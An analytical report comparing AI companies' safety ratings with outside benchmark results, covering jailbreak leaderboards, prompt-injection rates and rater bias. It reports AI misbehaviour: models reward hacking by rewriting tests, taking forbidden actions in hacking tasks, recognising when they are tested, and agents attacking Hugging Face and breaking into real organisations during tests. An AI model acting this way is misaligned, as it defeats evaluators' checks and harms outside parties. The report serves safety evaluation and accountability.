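The Future of Life Institute took the benchmark results in its July 2026 index from four public collections. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests covering social bias, needless refusals and resistance to harmful requests. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, and a model's score is the share it properly refuses. TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets on topics such as truthfulness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, averages six tests of dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and lower scores are better.

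| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 47.1 |

Grok ties with Google's model on three of the four and beats it on the last. The ties are less exact than they look. Gemini's published 0.87 on HELM Safety is the average of four tests and leaves out its zero on a fifth, BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The zero probably comes from a fault in the test run, since random guessing would score higher. Grok averages about 0.94 on the same four tests. On AIR-Bench, the error may instead understate Gemini's result. Its overall score of 0.77 is lower than all four of its category scores, which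 range from 0.81 to 0.85, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

Grok's AIR-Bench result is still clearly better than in December 2025, when the institute singled out xAI's score as exceptionally poor. Grok's weakest category in 2026 was content safety, which includes requests for child sexual abuse material. It scored 0.70 there, and only Mistral scored lower. TrustLLM scores differ little between companies, with all eight that have a result falling between 0.50 and 0.62.

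Grok did comparatively well in the Center for AI Safety's set of tests because of two of them. One uses expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse. Grok 4.3 scored 44%, GPT-5.5 84% and Gemini 99.5%, which appears to be the share of questions each model answered. The other measures needless harm in text adventure games, where Grok had the best score of any model. Grok did badly on a test of AI agents under attack, scoring 90.1 to Claude's 44.5 (higher is worse).

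On the honesty benchmark MASK, Grok 4.3 scored 48.3, just under the 50% limit that xAI was still using. This suggests that xAI's own figure of 27% for Grok 4.20, from a modified version of the test, is a poor guide to results on the standard version. Gemini scored 53.8, which would have exceeded xAI's limit, and GPT-5.5 scored 9.9.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI on safety, and Grok ranks third of eight on the center's benchmarks. The individual scores are public, though, and they include some of Grok's worst results as well as its best.

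### What it costs to get past the safeguards

Tests with fixed prompts mostly show how a model treats a careless user. Someone who wants help with a weapon will try to get around a refusal, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to measure how hard that is. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested four flagship models in July 2026: Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not test a Meta model.

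The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. It then prepared 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques, many from public sources, for getting around refusals. Software picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced specialist chose the other 500.

FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that someone can reuse on almost any request in a field. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team worked in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal.

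| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 specialist attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the specialist's attacks worked on Grok in at least one field. The specialist had not tailored them to any particular model.

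The cost is an estimate of the usage fees an attacker with FAR.AI's software would pay before finding one universal jailbreak. It is roughly the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of attacks the person would have to try and the number of attempts needed to judge each attack. At the random-search success rates, an attacker would have to try about 16 attacks to find one that worked on Grok and about 56 to find one that worked on Gemini. FAR.AI also adjusts for successful attacks that are near copies of one another, and assumes that the attacker drops weak candidates early.

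For the two models that never failed, the estimate is a lower bound. Even with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 4 in 1,000, so a universal jailbreak could exist but be very expensive to find. FAR.AI warns in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the result doesn't certify either model as secure.

The counts are a safer comparison than the dollar figures. Because the dollar estimate includes the developer's prices, a cheaper model will appear easier to break even if its defences are just as good. The estimate also assumes the attacker already has the toolkit, which took a team of specialists to build. But neither point comes close to explaining the gap between 448 successes and none.

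Automated graders counted an attack as successful if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful detail that a full answer would include. Staff labelled 600 answers by hand and, after rechecking the disagreements, found that the graders matched the human labels 89% of the time. The graders wrongly reported success in 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. They missed successes at nearly the same rate for Grok and Gemini, so the true counts are probably higher for both and the order would not change.

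GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, graded the attacks and might have been lenient towards another OpenAI product. Human labellers at first thought it had missed five successful attacks on GPT-5.5, but reviewers who rechecked them without knowing the earlier verdicts decided that none had succeeded.

FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate. A model might give detailed instructions that do not work, so a successful jailbreak is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. Timm and colleagues argue, however, that recent models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be stronger, so in that respect their results may make all four companies' models look safer than they are.

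The project may be circular. FAR.AI published the results alongside a minimum standard based on defences that some developers already use, and it cites Anthropic and OpenAI as examples, so it isn't surprising that their models pass. But a model passes by withstanding the attacks, and xAI and Google could use any defences that work. FAR.AI also gave the companies the full report before publication so that they could correct errors.

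xAI's work on biology seems to have paid off. The specialist found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four fields the newer model had about as many as the older one or more, and the launch post puts the cost of breaking its hacking safeguards at $24. This fits xAI's decision to build filters for biology and chemistry before it built any for hacking. But it is a bad sign for the chemistry filter, which had done well in the company's own tests.

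xAI also gives outsiders little reason to report such weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute found that the company's bug bounty excludes model behaviour and covers only conventional security flaws. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one in GPT-5.5's biological safeguards.

### Cheating and hijacked agents

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, tests for a different kind of failure. It measures reward hacking by how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. For example, a programming agent might rewrite a test instead of fixing the faulty code. iAfrica reports the tracker's results, based on TechCrunch's coverage.

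| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Grok and Gemini, both closed models, did worse than even the open-weight models near the bottom. Gray Swan tested only 25 of the situations an agent might meet, so the order of Grok and Gemini could easily change with a different set. The gap between either of them and OpenAI's model is too large for the choice of scenarios alone to explain. Gemini Flash is also Google's cheaper line, so its result is a poor measure of how the company's best model would do.

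Google's models were the best at resisting prompt injection through hidden instructions. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are cumulative, so if the attacks were independent, a model that fell for about one in six would reach Nvidia's figure after 15. iAfrica gives no prompt-injection figure for Grok and no results for Meta.

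Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, but it has close ties to the companies it rates. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's safety committee. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. The paper on an earlier prompt-injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 22 co-authors from outside Gray Swan. Eleven were from Meta, and others were from OpenAI, Anthropic and two government institutes, but none were from xAI or Google. Nvidia scored very badly and Google very well, which is some reassurance that these ties don't decide the scores.

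The British government's AI Security Institute has measured cheating too, on hacking tasks, counting any out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are far higher than the best rates in Gray Swan's tests, but the tasks, models and definitions differ, so a low rate on one test doesn't mean that a company's models rarely cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results don't show whether Grok or Muse would have done worse.

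### Why tests of the same Grok disagree

SplxAI, a security company, tested Grok 4 and OpenAI's older GPT-4o without the standing instructions a business would normally add. CyberScoop reports that GPT-4o scored 33% for security and 18% for safety, while Grok 4 scored 0.3% for security and 0.42% for safety. Grok 4 obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99% of prompt-injection attempts.

A different test puts the same two models in the opposite order. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models on safety, security and privacy, gives Grok 4 a score of 73 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks and GPT-4o only 51. The two projects used different attacks and scoring. SplxAI also deliberately tested a bare model, so its result is useful to a business thinking of building on Grok but is less informative about the Grok that people use on X, which comes with xAI's instructions and filters.

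SplxAI also sells a product that strengthens a model's instructions, so it benefits if a model looks bad without it. The company reports that basic guardrails fixed most of Grok's easier failures and that its tool then made the model refuse consistently. The finding that Grok depends heavily on added instructions is still plausible, since a few lines of instructions were enough to produce the Hitler posts of July 2025.

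In *aiXamine*, Grok's resistance to jailbreaks rises with each version, from 47 for Grok 3 to 78 for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 scored higher than Gemini 3, at 70, but well below GPT-5, at 90, and Claude 4.5, at 98. It lost most of its points on the only adaptive attack in the set, which it resisted 38% of the time, compared with 20% for Gemini and 96% for Claude. FAR.AI, which excluded adaptive attacks, found a later Grok easier to jailbreak than a later Gemini, so which of the two is more resistant seems to depend on the attacks and versions tested. Both are consistently easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's models.

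### Antisemitic content

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models between August and October 2025, just after Grok's Hitler posts. It held more than 25,000 conversations with them and scored how well each recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist claims. In the results, published in January 2026, Claude came first with 80 out of 100, Meta's Llama was next to last, and Grok was last with 21.

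Grok did better when the testers asked whether it agreed with a statement. It did worst when they gave it a document to summarise, scoring zero in several of those tests. This weakness differs from the one in July, when Grok copied the tone of the posts around it. A model that summarises an extremist text without comment is not necessarily endorsing it, but it could pass on a false claim without warning the reader.

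The league is a campaign group, and one of its three categories covers hostility to Zionism, where people disagree about what counts as prejudice. Grok scored below 35 in all three categories, so that one doesn't account for its ranking. Llama scored worst of four models in an earlier league test, published in March 2025, which did not include Grok. Meta objected that the league had used multiple-choice questions, which don't reflect how people talk to an assistant, and had tested the version for developers instead of the one in Meta's own products.

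### Why there is so little on Muse

The Future of Life Institute lists Muse Spark as "not available" on all four of its benchmark collections. Few outsiders had the direct access that benchmark teams usually need to send thousands of prompts when the institute gathered the results in May 2026. Llama was easy to test because anyone could download it, and Muse Spark Open gives outsiders that chance again.

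For now, the best outside evidence on Muse comes from testers that Meta chose. According to Meta, one of them, Apollo Research, found that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had studied. That makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust, since a model may behave better when it detects a test. Meta judged that the finding was no reason to delay the release.

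Meta summarised Apollo's findings itself and did not specify in its survey answers whether testers could publish on their own. However, its outside testers finished their safety tests before Muse Spark went into broad internal use, while OpenAI's finished theirs after that stage. xAI did not specify any outside tests in its card for Grok 4.1, and neither Apollo nor a government institute has published an evaluation of Grok comparable to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

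### Google's grades beside its test results

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both the tests and the grades, and Mistral is weak in both, but Google does worse in the tests than in the grades. The Future of Life Institute ranked Google third, with a C overall and a C for current harms, and gave xAI an F for both. On the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, the eight companies with results fall in the same order as in the institute's overall index, except that Google and xAI swap places, with xAI third and Google sixth.

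Reviewers had these numbers when they graded. The institute describes benchmark performance as the clearest dividing line in the domain on current harms. That is true of Mistral at the bottom, but it can't explain why Google finished so far ahead of xAI. Two of the domain's five other indicators probably matter most here. Google marks text and images made by its models so that software can recognise them, and the institute found no such marking at xAI. Google also has a less damaging incident record, which includes lawsuits over deaths that families link to chatbots but nothing like Grok's mass production of sexualised images.

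FAR.AI and Gray Swan published their findings after the evidence deadline, so reviewers could not have considered them. The findings would have made little difference to the ranking. Even with a failing grade for current harms, Google would have kept an overall score of at least 1.6, ahead of Meta. Google's rank rests mainly on its safety framework, published evaluations and governance. FAR.AI's counts are more useful than the ranking to a customer who wants to know which model is harder to misuse. In those counts, Gemini 3.1 Pro is much closer to Grok than to Claude.

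The same arithmetic limits how much xAI could gain from better benchmark results. If reviewers had given xAI Google's C for current harms, its score would have risen to about 0.9 or 1.0. That would put it roughly fifth, still below Meta, whose newest models had no benchmark results.

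## Whether the raters are biased against open or irreverent developers

The Future of Life Institute's panel graded xAI below Google for current harms, despite their similar benchmark results, largely because of Grok's record of public harm. But a critic could reasonably wonder whether reviewers go easier on companies they respect, and whether they would have treated Meta differently if it had never given its models away.

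### What the institute and its panel want

The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group as well as a rater. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. It also wants governments to impose binding safety rules, and low grades help it argue for them. In December 2025 its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the many poor grades on there being "fewer regulations on AI than on making sandwiches", according to The American Bazaar.

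This gives the institute a motive to grade everyone harshly, but no obvious motive to put Meta and xAI below their rivals. A poor grade for Anthropic, which presents itself as especially careful, is at least as useful as a poor grade for Meta or xAI to someone who wants new laws.

Two of the seven reviewers on the July 2026 panel founded advocacy groups. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal founded Evitable and initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute quotes Krueger on the index's web page calling the companies' lack of progress "scandalous". The other reviewers are academics who work on AI safety or governance, including Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, and Robert Trager, who runs a governance programme at Oxford.

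The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Believing that AI is dangerous affects what a reviewer regards as the minimum a company should do, though it isn't a conflict in the usual sense. A panel that included a sceptic like Yann LeCun would probably have graded existential safety quite differently.

Some of the indicators also reflect the Future of Life Institute's preferences. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey, endorsing its statement on superintelligence and having leaders who talk publicly about extreme risks. Another indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, or fine-tuning. The institute's entry for DeepSeek records only that the company released its frontier weights without safeguards that resist tampering. In practice, the only way to do well is to withhold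 the weights. The indicator doesn't measure marginal risk, so a developer gets no credit for showing that similar models were already available.

The ranking fits this complaint. The five companies best known for open models (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) all finished below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute also urged Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights".

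### How the companies answered

Mistral has made the most detailed objection. According to NDTV, it told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit the way it develops AI. It also argued in a statement to Axios that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on this risk because outsiders can examine them. Tegmark answered that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and got no response.

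Mistral's argument is fair for some indicators, such as the one on fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. An open developer can write one as easily as a closed one, and Meta did so in February 2025, when its best models were still open.

xAI's reply to the December 2025 edition was "Legacy media lies", which seems to have been an automated message. OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded to the same edition with general statements about their safety work and did not dispute the method. Axios, NDTV and Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, quote no reply from Meta to its July 2026 grade.

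Krishan asked the institute about the pattern of open and closed companies. He pointed out that the top four were all American with closed models, counting Meta as closed because of Muse Spark, but that xAI, also American and closed, scored nearly the same as DeepSeek, which is Chinese and open. Tegmark wondered whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been in the field the longest, but declined to speculate.

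In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute admitted to a different bias, writing that its method was "rather Western-centric" and could lower the scores of Chinese companies because it placed a high value on self-governance and information-sharing. It now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't mistake a different legal system for neglect. Its methodology describes no similar briefing on safety when customers run the model themselves. Adding one would partly answer Mistral's objection without lowering any standard.

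### Taking the institute's agenda out of the scores

To help measure the effect of the institute's views, the table shows the ranking recalculated from the July 2026 letter grades without the two domains that most reflect those views, existential safety and information sharing. The last column also drops current harms, which contains the fine-tuning indicator and the benchmarks.

| Company | Published overall score | Without existential safety and information sharing | Also without current harms |
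|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.68 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

On the four remaining domains, Meta is still fourth and xAI still seventh. Only Z.ai and Alibaba swap places. The letter grades are imprecise because the institute appears to round scores down, but the published totals narrow the range of possible scores. If it did round down, xAI's true four-domain average was at most about 0.73, and those of Z.ai and Alibaba were at least about 0.80, so rounding can't have put xAI behind them. xAI and DeepSeek are close enough that they might swap places.

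Removing the current harms domain as well moves xAI up to fifth, still far behind Meta. This is a weak defence of the company, because reviewers counted the sexualised images of real people in that domain. Leaving out harm to the public would be less fair to the victims and not obviously fairer to xAI.

The same calculation gives a more surprising result for earlier editions.

| Edition | Meta, published | xAI, published | Meta, four domains | xAI, four domains |
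|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| July 2025 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| December 2025 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| July 2026 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.43 |

xAI outscored Meta in the first three editions, but only because of the two domains closest to the institute's campaigns. Without them, Meta would have been ahead in December 2024 and December 2025 and level in July 2025. It would also have been fourth in December 2025 instead of sixth.

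xAI earned some of its advantage by answering the surveys and, from May 2025, publishing its system prompts. But the institute attributed Meta's poor information-sharing score in December 2025 partly to its leaders' public dismissal of existential risk, which is a penalty for an opinion. If Meta had matched xAI's 2.20 in that domain instead of scoring 0.85, its overall score would have been about 1.33, which is still poor but a D+ instead of a D. The institute's views probably lowered Meta's overall score in that edition by no more than that difference.

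Two of the indicators that look most self-serving, signing the statement on superintelligence and answering the survey, seem to have had little effect on grades. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, which no leader of the top three companies did, but Z.ai got the same D for information sharing as xAI. In July 2025, Anthropic and Google didn't answer the survey and got an A- and a B for information sharing, while xAI answered it and got a C+.

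### Whether withholding weights raises a grade

The fine-tuning indicator is one of nine in the current harms domain. If a reviewer weighted them equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. DeepSeek and Mistral would still fail. A similar change could have moved Meta up a place or two in December 2025, when the companies ranked fourth to sixth were 0.07 apart, but Meta's grade would still have been a D.

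Reviewers can give the indicator more weight than that, but there is little sign that they did. Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its best model, got a C- for current harms. Alibaba keeps its best model closed and got the same grade, while Meta and xAI also kept theirs closed and got a D- and an F. Another indicator in the domain favours open developers because it counts whether customers can run a frontier model privately. The institute still appears to credit Meta there with downloadable frontier weights, but on fine-tuning it credits Meta with protecting them, and only one of those can be true of Muse Spark.

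Meta's rise in 2026 is harder to interpret. It published its fuller safety framework on 7 April and released Muse Spark without the weights on 8 April, so the timing doesn't show which contributed more. The domain grades are weak evidence that reviewers didn't reward Meta for withholding the weights. Such a reward would have shown most clearly in current harms, where Meta's grade fell, though the new indicator on incidents may have hidden a gain. Withholding the weights may even have hurt Meta's grades, since reviewers had no benchmark results for Muse Spark.

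The framework explains at most about 0.06 of Meta's overall gain of 0.22. Information sharing, where Meta's survey answers counted, contributed between about 0.08 and 0.14. Risk assessment contributed up to 0.09, probably because Meta now had a long safety report to grade. But in 2024 reviewers had complained about Meta's open weights in this domain, so some may have been more lenient once the weights were closed. The evidence favours better documents and better engagement as the explanation for Meta's gain, though it can't rule out that closing the model also helped.

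OpenAI did the opposite when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its overall score rose from 2.10 in July to 2.31 in December, but its grade for current harms fell from a B to a C-, a larger drop than Anthropic's or Google's. The lawsuits over users' suicides are a more likely cause of that drop than the open weights. The institute told OpenAI to do more to prevent such deaths and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims", and made no recommendation about open weights. The institute had also replaced some of the tests in that domain between the two editions.

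The OpenAI comparison is a weak test because gpt-oss was less capable than OpenAI's best closed models. In 2026 the institute listed gpt-oss and Google's open Gemma family as non-frontier releases and recorded both companies' frontier weights as protected. Meta had drawn criticism when its best models were open. The raters seem to object to companies publishing their most capable models, rather than to open models in general. That position is defensible but disputed.

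Other raters' scores give little sign that openness lowers a company's score. SaferAI rated Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's in 2025, when Meta was still known for open releases. In Stanford CRFM's transparency index, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every domain, though Meta was in the bottom half and Mistral had lost 37 points since the previous year. IBM, which also publishes open models, came first with 95 out of 100, so an open developer can document its work thoroughly.

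The ratings may therefore include a small built-in penalty for open developers, probably worth less than a letter grade. A better test would need a company that publishes the weights of its best model and also has a strong safety framework, and none of the nine does both. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October will help only partly, because the institute will probably grade the stronger Muse models that Meta has kept closed.

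### Whether reviewers punish Grok's manner

None of the institute's indicators measures politeness. Its published comments on xAI concern missing tests, thresholds with no consequences, the lack of a visible safety team and the sexualised images. But individual grades are confidential, so a dislike of Grok's jokes could have influenced some of them.

Such a bias is more likely to come from the benchmarks. AIR-Bench rewards refusals, so a developer that deliberately lets its model answer more requests than rival models do will lose marks, even where the disagreement over what to refuse is a matter of taste. HELM Safety partly offsets this because one of its five tests, XSTest, penalises models for refusing harmless requests. Grok 4.3 scored 0.96 on XSTest, compared with 0.94 for Claude and GPT-5.5 and 0.75 for Gemini.

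Grok's Hitler posts of July 2025 provide a natural test of bias. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its July edition on 24 June, two weeks before the posts, and gave xAI 1.23. Reviewers could submit grades until 9 July, so one who graded at the last minute might have seen the news. In December, after the posts were widely known, xAI scored 1.17.

The small fall in xAI's overall score combines larger changes in opposite directions. Its grade for current harms dropped from a D+ to an F, which lowered the overall score by between 0.12 and 0.19. Its score for risk assessment rose from zero to 1.18 after it published model cards, which raised the overall score by about 0.20. Reviewers disgusted with the whole company would probably not have given it that much credit for its testing five months after the posts. The December edition also had no indicator for incidents, so the posts themselves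 may have lowered xAI's score very little.

One small piece of evidence suggests bias. xAI improved its framework at the end of December 2025, but reviewers lowered its framework grade from a D+ to a D in July 2026. The institute had already made their main complaint, about the thresholds, in December. Annoyance over the image scandal may have influenced the reviewers, or they may have become stricter. The lower grade reduced xAI's score by between 0.03 and 0.08, which is too little to explain its F.

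xAI's rankings are also evidence against a bias against an irreverent tone. xAI built Grok to be irreverent from the beginning, and the company still ranked above Meta, whose assistant is much blander, in three consecutive editions. If the institute favored either company, it was more likely xAI, since Musk was an early supporter of the institute and xAI did best in the domain that includes whether leaders warn the public about extreme risks.

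### Whether good grades predict good conduct

In 2026 the companies with the best grades had some of the most serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Meta disclosed its own case in August.

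None of this was public when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the panel couldn't have known about it, though some of Anthropic's break-ins may already have happened. The break-ins suggest that a good framework and extensive testing are not enough to contain a capable model. eWeek took the OpenAI case as a reason to test the security of the evaluation environment as well as the model.

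Grades probably still reflect conduct, though less than the rank order suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI had by far the strongest protection against jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, and neither has had anything like Grok's mass production of sexualised images. They also build models that are better at hacking, so a containment failure at those companies can do more damage. A company with weaker models may avoid such incidents without being more careful. As far as is publicly known, Grok hasn't broken into another company during testing. That may be because xAI has better containment, a less capable model or fewer tests, or because it hasn't disclosed a break-in.

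The index grades companies against the same standards whatever their models can do, so a C+ at a company with a very dangerous model may leave more risk than a D at a company with a modest one. Meta's and xAI's low grades are evidence that they do less than the leaders, but they can't show which company's practice falls furthest short of what its own models require.

Harm can also come from uses that a company permits. Press reports have linked Anthropic's technology to an American strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that the use he was asked about wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Krishan quotes Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, criticising red lines that are based on the type of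 use and not the outcome.

Reviewers were also harder on Anthropic, the top-rated company, than on xAI over military work. The institute reports that they explicitly weighed military use only when grading Anthropic, although xAI has committed to deploying AI for the military "without ideological constraints". The written criticism doesn't suggest that reviewers protected Anthropic, though it still got a B- for current harms, which may seem generous.

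### What disclosure costs and earns

Companies that publish their failures give graders more to criticise. Anthropic's entry on safety incidents describes a suspected Chinese espionage campaign that used its coding tool against about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. The public knows about the campaign because Anthropic detected and reported it. OpenAI admitted that outside testers had finished late, so the institute recommended earlier testing. xAI didn't answer the question in 2026 and received no such recommendation.

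Even so, disclosure seems to have helped these companies more than it hurt them. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment despite its admission, and Anthropic's reports on misuse count in its favour under information sharing. Reviewers credited Alibaba with properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Publishing model cards raised xAI's risk-assessment grade from an F, even though the cards contained several unflattering results.

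The penalty for silence was clearest in the governance domain, where a company with a documented failure could score above one that reviewers knew almost nothing about. Reviewers gave Alibaba a D- even though they noted that it had retaliated against an employee who reported a sexual assault. Z.ai, which had no reported case of retaliation, got an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies also had no reported incidents.

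The same problem affected xAI, whose F in governance was based largely on a lack of evidence. If xAI had kept its December score of 1.20 in that domain, its overall score would have been at least 0.73, a D- instead of an F, but it would still have ranked seventh.

The bias in favour of disclosure has the strongest evidence of the possible biases, and the institute partly intends it. Its effect is large enough to have turned xAI's overall grade into a failing one, but xAI could have avoided some of that effect by answering a survey it had completed three times before.
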